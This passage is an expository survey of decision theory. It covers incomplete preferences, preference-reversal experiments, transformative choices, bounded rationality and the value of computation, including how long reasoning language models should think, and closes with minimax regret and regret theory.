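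Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that this representation covers every case of the kind. If preferences over lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions except completeness, with continuity slightly strengthened, there is a set U of utility functions such that

L ≾ M exactly when Σₓ L(x) · u(x) ≤ Σₓ M(x) · u(x) for every u in U,

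where L(x) is the probability that lottery L gives to result x. Bewley's rule has the same form, but it varies the probabilities and keeps one utility function.

Averaging the functions gives ordinary expected utility again. The average, shown in the last column of the table, agrees with every preference the agent does have, which is the kind of single function Robert Aumann looked for in 1962. But it makes the two original careers exactly equal, so a $1,000 raise settles the choice, and the averages no longer show that she was ever unable to decide.

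The set of functions has an odd consequence. If a third job, negotiating contracts for an orchestra, is worth 5.5 on u₁ and 6.5 on u₂, she can't rank it against either law or music. But she prefers a coin toss between law and music to the orchestra job, because the toss is worth 6 on u₁ and 7 on u₂. A principle called Negative Dominance forbids preferring a gamble to an option when you prefer none of the gamble's possible results to that option. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that incomplete preferences over a rich enough range of outcomes cannot satisfy both this principle and independence, and presents the result as a reason to explore theories without independence. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) uses a similar principle to argue that the ranking of outcomes for whole populations is complete.

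Someone with a gap in her preferences can still act. On Amartya Sen's account of maximisation, she may take any option that is not worse than another, so she may become a lawyer or a clarinettist. The theory does not predict which she will become. (Whether other people could exploit her gaps through a series of trades is a separate question, taken up later.)

It is hard to measure how common such gaps are, because experiments usually make people choose. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked more than 1,300 people online to compare pairs of bets. One bet, for example, paid $2 if a dictionary's word of the day was a verb and $14 if it was not. Participants could choose a bet, say they were indifferent, or say they did not know. To give them a reason not to guess, the researchers estimated each person's preferences from these answers and paid her according to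 what the estimate implied she would choose in a question she never saw.

In the main sample, 39 per cent of people said at least once that they did not know, but this answer came up in only about 3 per cent of all comparisons. Doubt about the probability of a verb was not the main reason, since 36 per cent of those who were certain of their estimate still reported a gap, and the share hardly changed when the researchers stated the probability. The gaps seem to lie mostly in people's tastes for risk, as in the model with several utility functions, rather than in their beliefs, as in Bewley's model.

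When the same people answered the questions without the option to decline, they were much more likely to violate transitivity, and 95 per cent of them reversed at least one preference they had stated in the other task. They reversed themselves most often on the questions that others had said they couldn't answer, so carelessness probably doesn't explain all the reversals. Completeness and transitivity failed together in the experiment in *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026). Modelling a person with several utility functions cannot account for all such behaviour, because an agent who follows them never has cyclic preferences.

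### Preferences formed by the question

When people have no settled preference, the form of a question may determine their answer. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) tested this in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, using pairs of bets with about equal expected value. Each pair had a P bet, with a high probability of a modest win, and a $ bet, with a lower probability of a large win. In one pair, the P bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, while the $ bet gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

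The 173 students chose between the bets in each pair and, about an hour later, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the P bet about half the time, but 127 of them set a higher price on the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it.

Suppose a student prices the P bet at $4 and the $ bet at $6, but chooses the P bet over the $ bet. If the prices are accurate, no utility function fits her answers, because she finds the $ bet as good as $6, prefers $6 to $4, and finds $4 as good as the P bet, yet prefers the P bet to the $ bet.

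Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people naming a price start from the amount to be won and don't adjust it downwards enough, whereas people choosing between two bets have no such starting point. The prices fit this account, since the students overpriced the $ bets by $3.56 on average but did not overprice the P bets. When a second group of 66 students stated the most they would pay for a bet, the overpricing disappeared, and reversals followed 51 per cent of choices of the P bet, compared with 83 per cent in the first group. In a third experiment, 14 students played for money after long instructions and repeated chances to change their answers, and still reversed 56 per cent of the time.

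The psychologists then took the experiment to the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran it for customers gambling with their own money. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, analysed 53 complete games by 44 players. The players chose the P bet 229 times and later put a higher price on the $ bet in 185 of those cases, or 81 per cent. A habit of overvaluing bets could have contributed to these reversals. But the game also included unfavourable bets, which players would pay to avoid, and for these the same habit would have worked against the predicted reversal. The players still reversed in 76 per cent of the relevant cases.

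The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the effect in 1979, but it persisted under real payments and several other controls. It was still hard to interpret, because the selling procedure reveals a person's true price only if she satisfies the independence axiom. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman used a procedure that does not rely on this axiom. They attributed only about a tenth of reversals to intransitive preferences and about two-thirds to overpricing the $ bet. James Cox and Grether found in 1996 that when people priced bets in repeated auctions, their prices came largely into line with their choices after a few rounds. These people may have discovered preferences they already had, or they may have formed them during the auctions.

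Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec argued in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) that people's valuations start from an arbitrary number and are consistent only relative to it. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number, said whether they would buy each product for that many dollars, and then stated the most they would pay. Some of the purchases were real. Students with above-median numbers offered between 57 and 107 per cent more than the others, depending on the product. For the keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines than for the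 other.

In another of their experiments, people heard an unpleasant noise, and then one group said whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents and another group whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payments they would accept to hear it for various lengths of time. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group asked for about 40. Both groups wanted more for longer noises. An economist who saw only one group's answers would find sensible, stable preferences.

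Attempts to repeat these results had mixed success. A Swedish team led by Oscar Bergman reproduced the effect for consumer goods in 2010. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a much weaker effect than the original. A large experiment with bottles of wine, published in 2020 by Konstantinos Ioannidis and two colleagues, found no effect of an obviously random price. The evidence that a meaningless number can greatly shift valuations is therefore much weaker than the evidence for preference reversals.

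Behavioural economists usually treat both findings as departures from what people really want. Rizzo observes that even those who deny that people have stable preferences before choosing tend to bring them back as a standard, by asking what someone would choose if she were unbiased and fully informed. Buchanan needed no such standard, because he saw forming a preference as part of choosing. Rizzo's example is a living will. Someone who has never thought about being kept alive by machines may have no existing preference about it, but she can form one that is her own. The reversals show that people often lack a ready-made ranking, but not that everything they settle on after careful thought is equally arbitrary.

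### Choices that change the chooser

Buchanan's 1979 essay "Natural and Artifactual Man" objects to explaining choices by genes and upbringing. It also distinguishes natural man, who responds to stimuli rather like Buchanan's dog (a comparison reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 2229*, 2017), from artifactual man, who is partly his own product. Artifactual man can imagine different people he might become, and his choices help to make him one of them.

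Education was Buchanan's main example. He objected to economists' description of it as an investment that raises a person's future income, because someone who spends years acquiring knowledge becomes a different person and must then, in words quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Buchanan on Becoming*, "embody a different 'utility function.'" A student who comes to love difficult music has acquired a new taste rather than a better way of satisfying her old ones. Buchanan also argued that liberty can't be defended merely as a means of getting people what they already want, because they want liberty so that they can become who they want to become, and they don't yet know who that is.

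The essay doesn't explain how someone should decide whether to become a different person. The philosopher L. A. Paul addressed this question in *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way, as with tasting a durian for the first time. It is personally transformative if it changes what she cares about most. Paul argued that having a first child is often both. A woman who wants to decide by considering what being a parent would be like for her can't give that outcome a utility beforehand. She also has to decide whether to use her present preferences or those of the parent she would become. Paul suggested that people can choose such an experience to discover who they will become, or reject it because they don't want to find out.

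Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), replied that expected-utility theory can handle both difficulties. A woman who does not know how much she would value being a parent can assign probabilities to the possible utilities, using what she knows about herself and what parents report. If becoming a parent would change her preferences, she can give each of her possible selves a weight and take the weighted average of their utilities.

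Suppose she now gives having a child a utility of 4 and remaining childless 6. She thinks there is a 0.8 chance that as a parent she would value having the child at 9, and a 0.2 chance that she would value it at only 2. Her possible parent selves therefore value it on average at 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6. If she gives her future self a weight of w and her present self the rest, having a child is worth

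(1 − w) × 4 + w × 7.6 = 4 + 3.6w.

Staying childless is worth 6 if her tastes do not change, so she should have the child only if w is above about 0.56.

The calculation answers Paul's claim that the theory offers no guidance, but the result depends on how much weight a person gives to the preferences of her future selves, which the theory does not specify. Pettigrew thinks this weight can depend on how much a future self has in common with the present one. If so, a woman who expects parenthood to change her greatly may have reason to give less weight to the enthusiasm she would feel as a parent. But if she gives future selves too much weight, she has a reason to take a drug that would make her delighted with whatever happened to her.

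The average also requires the selves' utilities to be on a common scale. Doubling all the parent's utilities would leave the parent's preferences unchanged, but it would raise 7.6 to 15.2, and having a child would then have the higher average whenever w was above about 0.18. Economists face the same problem when they add up the utilities of different people. Pettigrew recognised it and proposed ways to match the scales, but these require assumptions beyond the usual axioms.

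### Uncertainty about one's own tastes

Pettigrew's treatment of unknown utilities relies on a general defence of expected-utility theory. A person who does not know what she will want is uncertain about a fact, her own future taste, and the theory can already deal with uncertain facts. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), the economist David Kreps showed how such uncertainty could appear in behaviour.

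Suppose a diner must book a restaurant a week ahead. One serves only steak, another only salmon, and a third serves both. She thinks she is equally likely to be in the mood for meat or for fish.

| Dish | Meat mood | Fish mood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steak | 10 | 3 |
| Salmon | 4 | 8 |

The steak restaurant is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5 to her, and the salmon restaurant 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 6. At the third she can order steak in one mood and salmon in the other, so it is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9. She should accept a loss of up to 9 − 6.5 = 2.5 in utility to keep the decision open. A diner who already knew which dish she would want would gain nothing from the longer menu.

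In general, the value of a menu A is

V(A) = Σₛ P(s) · max over x in A of u(x, s),

where each s is a possible taste. Kreps started from a person's complete and transitive ranking of menus. He added that a longer menu is never worse, and that if some extra dishes add nothing to a menu, they also add nothing once it has grown in other ways. Anyone whose ranking meets these conditions chooses menus as if she were uncertain about her taste and expected to pick the best dish once she knew it. An observer can thus detect the uncertainty without asking about it. He cannot recover its probabilities, however, because the value of a menu depends only on the products P(s) · u(x, s). If the probability of the meat mood were 0.25 instead of 0.5, doubling the utilities in that mood and cutting those in the fish mood by a third would leave the value of every menu unchanged.

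The defence shows that expected-utility theory does not require people to know what they will want. The diner can wait until she knows what she wants before ordering, and she has good reason to pay for the chance to do so. This weakens Buchanan's claim that someone with a complete plan has nothing left to learn about what she wants.

It does less well with the two careers. If the person gives u₁ and u₂ a probability of one half each, her expected utilities are the averages in the earlier table, and the $1,000 raise decides her career. A defender can say that the raise should decide it if she considers the two functions equally likely to express what she wants. But a person who can't compare the careers may also be unable to put precise probabilities on the two ways of valuing them. One could model preference reversals by adding a taste for each way of asking the question, but this would only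 restate the finding. Paul's case is different again, because having a child helps to create the parent's tastes, whereas the diner's mood does not depend on where she books.

Even in the restaurant example, the calculation needs a list of the tastes she might have. Suppose a fourth restaurant also serves lentils, at a small extra charge. Lentils are worth 1 to her in either mood, so she would never order them and won't pay to have them on the menu. During the week she reads a book about how farms and fisheries treat animals, and decides to stop eating meat and fish. Her table had no column for that taste. Kreps's theorem does not help her add one, because the tastes it yields come from her ranking of menus, which she made before the idea occurred to her. She could not have filled in a column for "some other taste", just as the cook could not fill in one for the state "something else".

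## When the best act is too costly to compute

Even with every state, probability and utility in her table, an agent may be unable to find the best act in the time she has. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) begins with a passage from 1967 in which Savage himself raised this problem. To comply with his theory, someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the work cost more than the prize. The theory requires her to act on everything that follows from what she knows, and the digit follows from the definition of π, so she violates the theory if she gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of 0.1.

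The rules that use a set of probabilities don't make the best act easier to compute. Maxmin, for example, needs an expected utility for every distribution in the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* points out that not every alternative to expected utility is a model of limited reasoning.

### Settling for good enough

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, wrote that there was a complete lack of evidence that people perform the theory's calculations in choices of any complexity, or that they could. He wanted a theory of rational choice for agents with the information and computing power that people really have. The name "bounded rationality" came in 1957, according to Competition Policy International, a journal that reprinted the paper. Simon later called his procedure satisficing. It has four steps:

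1. The agent sets an aspiration level, which divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones.
2. She examines acts one at a time, working out what might follow from each.
3. She takes the first act whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, and stops looking.
4. If satisfactory acts are easy to find, she raises her aspiration level for the next choice. If they are hard to find, she lowers it or looks for acts she had not considered.

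Suppose the cook will accept any act whose possible results are all worth at least 4.5. She rejects the bowl, which could leave her with 0, and accepts the saucer, whose results are worth 5.8 and 4.8. She has not used probabilities or considered throwing the egg away. If she had considered throwing it away first, she would have done so, because the results are worth 4.9 and 5. But on her own probabilities, throwing it away has an expected utility of only 4.91, against 5.70 for the saucer. Starting with a level of 5 would not help, because no act guarantees that much, and when she lowers the level to 4.9, throwing the egg away is the only act that passes.

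Simon also allowed a separate aspiration level for each thing the agent cares about, which suits people who have no complete ranking of their options. The person choosing between law and music had two ways of valuing her life and no way of combining them. If she insists on at least 6 on both, music qualifies because it scores 7 and 6, while law fails because it scores 5 and 8. She can then choose without a rate of exchange between the two, though she still needs a reason for setting those levels.

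The fourth step allows for some of the inventiveness that Shackle found missing from the standard theory. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option could lead to either a very large profit or ruin, and nobody could compute the probability of either. They were extremely reluctant to limit themselves to the options he gave them, and tried to invent safer ones.

### What a computation is worth

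A defender of maximisation can argue that the agent should choose the best aspiration level. Simon showed how this would work for someone selling a house who must accept or refuse each offer before the next one arrives. Suppose she gets one offer a day, equally likely to be $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, and must sell by the third day. If she waits until the third day, she can expect $16,000. On the second day she should therefore refuse $14,000 and accept $18,000, and it makes no difference whether she accepts $16,000. Her expected price at the start of the second day is (16,000 + 16,000 + 18,000) / 3, or about $16,667, so on the first day she should accept only $18,000.

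To do this, she needs to know the probabilities of all the later offers. Simon thought that a real seller would start with a high price, watch the offers that came in and adjust her price, without calculating any probabilities.

One can treat thinking in the same way as waiting for another offer. The value of a computation is the expected utility of acting after it, minus the expected utility of the best act available without it, minus its cost:

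value = E[maxₐ EU(a | result)] − maxₐ EU(a) − cost.

In an example from Lipman, a player chooses between two options. One pays $100. The other pays $200 unless a certain 500-digit number is prime, in which case it pays nothing. The player thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the number is prime, and her utility equals dollars. Without any computation, the second option is worth 0.6 × $200 = $120 on average, so she takes it. If she first finds out whether the number is prime, she can take $200 when it is not and $100 when it is. That is worth 0.6 × $200 + 0.4 × $100 = $160 on average, so the computation is worth $40 minus its cost. A computation that could not change her choice would be worth nothing.

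Suppose a full test costs $15. She could also spend $2 on a quick check that finds a factor in half the cases where the number is not prime.

| Plan | Expected winnings | Expected cost | Value of the computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No computation | $120 | $0 | $0 |
| Quick check only | $130 | $2 | $8 |
| Full test only | $160 | $15 | $25 |
| Quick check, then full test if it finds no factor | $160 | $12.50 | $27.50 |

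The last plan is the best because there is a 0.3 chance that the quick check will make the full test unnecessary.

These calculations use a probability that Savage's theory does not allow. Whether the number is prime is a matter of logic, so one of the two possibilities is not a way the world could be. Lipman adopts a solution philosophers had proposed, which lets an agent treat a logically impossible state as possible until she rules it out by reasoning.

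### The regress

Comparing the four plans took more arithmetic than the original choice. If that arithmetic cost the player $30, she would lose more than the $27.50 she gained. She could first estimate whether the comparison was worthwhile, but the estimate would also take time.

In *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996), the economist John Conlisk calls the original problem P and the problem of how much effort to put into it F(P). But F(P) leaves out the effort of solving F(P) itself, so the agent also needs to solve F(F(P)), and so on without end. Savage had suspected in 1954 that treating calculation as an act would lead to this kind of regress.

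Economists who add the cost of thinking to a problem P usually stop at the enlarged problem, F(P), and assume that the agent solves it perfectly. Conlisk accepts this as a practical compromise, but he asks why someone who cannot solve P should be able to solve F(P), which is often harder. People might learn by trial and error how long to think, but only if they faced a series of problems that all called for the same amount of thought, and even then they might not settle on that amount.

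Lipman tried to show that the regress does not undermine the idea of a limited maximiser. A model of the choice facing the player with the 500-digit number should include her uncertainty about the number and her ways of reducing it, such as using a calculator. She may not know whether the calculator can handle so many digits, so the model should also include that uncertainty and ways of reducing it, such as buying a book of algorithms. Each round adds options, which bring new uncertainty. Lipman asked whether the process ever produces a complete list of options, one that contains every way of reducing the player's uncertainty about the options on it.

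Even an infinite sequence of rounds one, two, three and so on is not generally enough. A plan might use one computation from each round in turn, without end, so that no single round contains it. Lipman therefore used infinite ordinals to continue the construction past all the finite rounds. He proved that it eventually stops adding options if there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of the uncertainty one computation can address. The player then takes whichever option on the final list seems best to her.

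The economist building the model goes through these rounds, not the player, so the proof does not establish how long the player should think. It also does not show how to construct the final list. Lipman takes the player's first impression of each option as given and accepts that it may be badly wrong. Conlisk doubts that the end of such a sequence has to match any problem a decision maker really faces.

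Lipman's result shows that we can describe a limited agent as a maximiser without contradiction. But until we specify the agent's first impressions, that description fits almost any behaviour. A player who takes the $100 at once and one who spends a week on the number can both count as maximisers, as can the collector who swapped her prints in a circle.

### The best program for the machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian criticised the statistician I. J. Good's second type of rationality, which he defined as maximising expected utility while taking into account the time and effort of deliberation. If an agent must find the best sequence of computations for each decision, the search may take longer than the decision itself. Russell and Subramanian proposed judging the agent's program instead, by how well it does over all the situations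 the agent may meet.

For a machine M and a set of environments **E** with known probabilities, let V(l, M, **E**) be the expected utility that results from running program l. The agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, **E**), taken over all the programs l that M can run.

Some program always meets this standard, because a machine with limited memory can run only a finite number of programs and at least one of them must do best. The utility function belongs to the designer, and the program need not contain it or calculate any expected utilities.

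Their main illustration is a machine that reads the address on each letter and has to send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. In a smaller example, an agent has three procedures for choosing an act. One takes 2 seconds and gives a result worth 0.2 on average, another takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, and the slowest takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7. If the agent knows it has 10 seconds, it should run the slowest. But suppose the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in those 10 seconds, and the agent must then act on the best result it has. The slowest procedure has a 0.3 chance of finishing in time, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the agent runs the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one, it has a 0.5 chance of stopping with only the first result and a 0.3 chance of having both. This is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no other order does better.

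The machine does not face a regress, because the designer settles how long it computes by choosing its program. But the designer's own time is limited, and finding the best program can be extremely hard. Russell and Subramanian admitted that they could not name the best chess program for a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory. They therefore defined a weaker standard, which a program meets if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well as any rival on the original machine. Both standards also require the designer to list the environments, and the original one requires their probabilities too.

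Buchanan charged that a maximiser does not deliberate. A bounded-optimal program, like the chess program, may weigh alternatives, but it does not choose how long to search by maximising anything. People must likewise begin some deliberations without first deliberating about whether to begin, or they would never start. A limited agent therefore cannot decide everything by maximising, which is part of what Buchanan believed. But whatever settles the remaining decisions may be just as mechanical, because it may be a habit or a line in a program.

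### Explaining people's shortcuts

In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths applied similar reasoning to the human mind. A researcher identifies the problem that a mental process solves, lists procedures the brain might use and estimates the resources each would need. She then works out which procedure gives the best results after deducting for the resources it uses, and compares that procedure's predictions with what people do. If they don't match, she revises her assumptions about the mind's procedures and the resources they need.

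One of their applications is anchoring, in which people estimating a quantity stay too close to the number they started from. If people improve an estimate in small steps and each step takes time, it can be sensible to stop before the error is gone. On this account, the bias results from a good use of limited time.

A researcher who is free to choose the costs can make any behaviour look optimal. If someone buys the first house she sees, the researcher can assume that she finds searching hard, and if she visits fifty, that she finds it easy or enjoys it. Conlisk made a similar complaint about ordinary utility maximisation, that economists see where the empirical arrow falls and "there we paint the utility bullseye", choosing the utility function to fit the behaviour.

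There are also many ways to measure the effort of thinking. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, describes one that depends on how far deliberation shifts an agent's probabilities of taking each option. Going from an even chance of taking either of two options to certainty of taking one counts as one bit, whether the agent had to find out that a 500-digit number was even, which takes a glance at the last digit, or that it was prime. Measuring effort in seconds would give very different results for the two cases and could lead to different predictions.

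The remedy is to fix or vary the penalties for time and error independently of the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues varied both in experiments published in 2018. As the theory predicted, people moved further from their starting number when errors were penalised more heavily, and less far when time was. This is good evidence that people respond to these penalties, but it does not show that they respond in the best possible way.

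### When a simple rule beats an optimal one

Poor inputs are another reason to avoid a complicated calculation, since they can lead to a bad answer even when the calculation takes no time. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) tested this for the problem of dividing money among investments. The simplest rule gives each investment an equal share. The standard optimising method, which Harry Markowitz introduced in the 1950s, finds the shares with the best balance of average return and risk. For 25 investments, it needs 25 average returns and 325 variances and covariances.

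The average returns are particularly hard to estimate. If a fund's return typically varies by 20 percentage points from year to year, a ten-year average has a standard error of about 6 points, which may be as large as the average return. The optimising method then puts too much money into funds that happened to do well.

DeMiguel and his colleagues compared equal splitting with 14 models on seven data sets. None consistently did better than equal splitting on measures that included return relative to risk, even though several were designed to cope with estimation error. The researchers calculated that Markowitz's standard method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal splitting with 25 investments, and about 6,000 months with 50.

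Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in *In Defense of Optimization* (2010) that the problem was estimating returns from short periods of recent data. When they used longer histories, or simple but plausible assumptions about returns, the optimised portfolios usually did better than equal splitting. Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou reported in 2011 that mixing equal splitting with a more sophisticated rule could beat equal splitting alone. These replies defend optimisation only when it has better inputs.

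The study therefore gives a different reason for using simple rules than Simon does. Simon's agent lacks the computing power to find the best act. The investor can compute the optimal portfolio in a fraction of a second but does so using the wrong probabilities, so more computing power would not help. Equal splitting also succeeds partly because of the setting. An investor choosing between two funds should not split the money equally if one plainly charges higher fees for the same investments.

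### How long a language model should think

Reasoning models are language models whose training leads them to write out intermediate steps before answering. Each step takes time and money, so the player's problem arises with every question. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, a study released at the end of 2024 by Xingyu Chen and colleagues, found that some early models reasoned for far too long. One produced 13 solutions when asked to add 2 and 3. On the study's mathematics problems, a model's first solution was usually correct, so later ones rarely improved the answer.

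On harder problems, extra steps can be worth taking. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues made a model continue by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 50 to 57 per cent, so without the added word it would have stopped too early on some of them.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported that reasoning models wrote more before answering as puzzles became harder. Near the point where the models began to fail completely, they wrote less, although they had room to continue. Critics objected that some of the puzzles required answers too long for the models to write out and that others had no solution. The shorter reasoning is also not necessarily a mistake. If further thought has almost no chance of producing a correct answer, the value of more computation is negative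 and the model should stop.

Developers can train a model to make this trade-off. Nicolò De Sabbata, Griffiths and colleagues did so in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) by rewarding a model for reasoning that made the correct answer more likely and penalising it for length. Their models generated 20 to 37 per cent less text than models using standard methods, with similar accuracy. In *L1* (2025), Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck trained a model to follow a length that the user requests. In both cases, training takes the place of Russell and Subramanian's designer, and the model learns when to stop without having to calculate the value of each further step.

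The problem is more serious for AI agents that pursue a goal over hours or days. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, lists runaway use of resources among their recurring failures. An operating system can stop a program that exceeds a limit, but it doesn't relate that limit to the program's goal. Foster wants resource budgets to become a basic part of how people build such agents. A fixed budget would still stop an agent that was about to finish as readily as one that was repeating steps without making progress. Treating the two differently requires an estimate of what the next step is worth, and making that estimate uses part of the budget.

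## Regret

People use the word "regret" for a feeling about a past decision. Decision theorists also use it for a rule for choosing, and computer scientists for a measure of how well a learner has done. All three uses compare what an agent got with what it could have got by acting differently. An expected-utility maximiser can notice that difference, as the cook would after breaking a rotten egg into the bowl. It is less clear whether the cook can blame herself for it, or should have tried to keep it small.

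### What people regret

Psychologists distinguish regret from disappointment. *Once bitten, twice shy* explains that people feel disappointment when they compare their result with a better one the same choice might have brought, and regret when they compare it with a better one a different choice would have brought. A cook who uses the saucer and finds a rotten egg gets 4.8, and she may be disappointed because a good egg would have given her 5.8. Her regret is only 0.2, because throwing the egg away would have given her 5.

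A maximiser that reasoned well may wish it had acted differently, but it has no mistake to correct. People can also feel regret after reasoning well. *Different Attentional Patterns for Regret and Disappointment* describes gambling experiments in which researchers produce regret by showing participants what the rejected gamble would have paid. That payoff is little evidence of whether the choice was sensible.

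According to decision-justification theory, regret has a second component, self-blame for having decided badly. Such self-blame seems to matter a great deal in people's lives. Towers, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?*, asked a random sample of New Zealand voters about their greatest regret in life. Of the 500 people whose answers they analysed, 57 per cent said that the decision or event had contradicted their own rules for living. These people reported more intense regret than the others, and so did people who thought the decision had been poorly justified at the time.

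People had made these decisions an average of 22 years earlier, so those who knew how badly things had turned out may have misremembered how good their reasons were. *Regret on Choice of Colorectal Cancer Screening Modality* avoids this problem, because the researchers asked people, before anyone knew the result, whether they regretted their choice of test. Some already did, which the researchers attribute to people blaming themselves for how they had decided.

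Buchanan's followers are therefore right that an ideal maximiser lacks an important kind of regret, though it can have the milder kind. An agent with limited computing power can have both kinds, because it may find that it stopped thinking too soon.

### Choosing to limit regret

An agent could also take regret into account before choosing. Minimax regret, a rule Savage proposed in 1951, does this without probabilities. The regret of an act in a state is the best payoff available in that state minus the act's payoff. The agent finds the largest regret each act could bring and chooses the act for which this is smallest.

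Suppose act A pays 8 in one state and 2 in the other, and act B pays 5 in the first state and 4 in the second. The table shows their regrets and what happens when a third act, C, becomes available.

| Act | Payoffs | Regrets with A and B on offer | Largest | Regrets with C added | Largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8, 2 | 0, 2 | 2 | 0, 7 | 7 |
| B | 5, 4 | 3, 0 | 3 | 3, 5 | 5 |
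| C | 0, 9 | | | 8, 0 | 8 |

The agent chooses A when only A and B are available. When C is added, she chooses B, even though she does not want C and the payoffs of A and B have not changed.

This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that an unchosen option must not affect the choice among the others. An expected-utility maximiser always satisfies it. If she gives the first state a probability above 0.4, A has a higher expected utility than B whether or not C is available.

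The violation lets whoever sets the menu influence the choice. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that if an option is the best in at least one state, someone can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitable extra option. A planner who wants B could get it by proposing C, knowing that nobody would build C. The violation also makes the agent harder to describe. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player who minimises regret over a set of probabilities is indifferent among three moves, but strictly prefers one of the remaining two when the third is removed. No single ranking of the moves fits both responses, so a theorist has to specify the player's choice from each menu separately.

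Defenders of the rule deny that C is irrelevant. Without C, the most the agent can get in the second state is 4, so choosing A risks giving up 2. With C available, she could get 9 in that state, so choosing A risks giving up 7. If she cares about missed opportunities, the availability of C is relevant to how she evaluates A.

The dependence on the menu also has limits. The economist Jörg Stoye replaced the violated condition with a weaker one. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) also uses this weaker condition to derive a version of the rule for agents who receive data before acting. Under Stoye's condition, the agent may choose an added option that is not strictly the best in any state, but adding it cannot make her switch from one old option to another. For example, if an act paying 7 and 3 were added to the original pair, she would choose it instead of A because its largest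 regret is only 1, but its presence could not make her switch to B. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that the condition therefore rules out the decoy effect, in which a seller makes a product more attractive by placing a plainly worse version beside it.

Minimax regret is also less cautious than maxmin. The most cautious maxmin agent took a ticket paying $1 on red from Ellsberg's urn over one paying a million dollars on black. An agent minimising regret takes the black ticket, since choosing it could cost her at most $1, while choosing the red one could cost her a million. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) compares which conditions such rules satisfy. Maxmin ranks two acts the same way whatever else is on the menu, but violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition. Minimax expected regret, which uses a set of probabilities, satisfies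 a version of independence within each menu, but its ranking of two acts can change from one menu to another.

An agent who has probabilities can minimise her expected regret and still maximise expected utility. An act's expected regret is the probability-weighted average of the best payoffs in each state, minus the act's expected utility. That average is the same for every act on the menu, so the act with the lowest expected regret has the highest expected utility. With even chances, A has an expected regret of 1 and an expected utility of 5, while B has an expected regret of 1.5 and an expected utility of 4.5. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* proves that a rule based on regrets can satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives only if it reduces to minimising expected cost under some probabilities.

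### Regret theory

In 1982 David Bell, and independently Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, proposed that people anticipate the feeling of regret and choose partly to avoid it. The utility of an outcome then depends on what the rejected option would have yielded in the same state. In a common form of the theory, the agent prefers act f to act g when

Σₛ P(s) · Q(u(f(s)) − u(g(s))) > 0.

Q measures how strongly she feels a difference in utility, d. She feels a negative difference as regret and a positive one as rejoicing, and Q(−d) = −Q(d). If Q(d) = d, the formula gives expected utility. Regret theorists assume that Q grows faster than d, so one large regret counts for more than two regrets half its size.

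Preferences of this kind can go round in a circle. Take three equally likely states and three acts with these utilities:

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| G | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| H | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Each act has an expected utility of 10/3, so a maximiser is indifferent between them. If Q squares the size of each difference and keeps its sign, the agent prefers F to G, because F beats G by 2 in the first state and loses by 1 in each of the other two, which gives (4 − 1 − 1)/3 = 2/3. By the same arithmetic she prefers G to H and H to F, the sort of cycle that a money pump exploits.

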